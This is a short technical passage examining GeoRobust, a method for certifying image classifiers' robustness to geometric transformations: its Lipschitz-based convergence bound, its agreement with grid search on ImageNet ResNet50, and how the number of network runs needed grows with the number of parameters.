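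Wang and colleagues base their claim of a guarantee on convergence. They proved that interpolated geometric transformations have a finite Lipschitz constant, and they cite earlier proofs for convolutional networks and vision transformers. The search must then approach the true minimum eventually. After T rounds with n parameters, their theorem limits the remaining error to

K(T + 1)^(−1/n),

where K is the true Lipschitz constant of the margin, with each parameter range scaled to a length of 1. For four parameters and the 150 rounds allowed in the ImageNet tests, this limit is about 0.29K. Reducing it to 0.01K would take about 100 million rounds. The theorem would give a sound bound only if GeoRobust used a proven value of K.

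They also compared GeoRobust with a grid search, whose results they treat as ground truth. On five tests with one parameter, the two methods gave identical shares. With all four parameters on an ImageNet ResNet50, both gave 46%, but GeoRobust took about 1,300 network runs and 4.5 seconds, while the grid search took 100,000 runs and 251 seconds. Across the seven combinations of transformations on that network, GeoRobust never reported a higher share than the grid search. These comparisons make frequent errors unlikely, but a grid search can also miss a narrow drop in the margin.

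A proven constant would make the search sound, but the number of network runs needed would depend heavily on the number of parameters. If the margin could change by at most 1,000 across the full range of any one parameter, and its lowest value on an evenly spaced grid was 1, slightly more than 500 runs would be enough for a proof with one parameter. With four parameters changing together, the same spacing would already need more than 60 billion runs.
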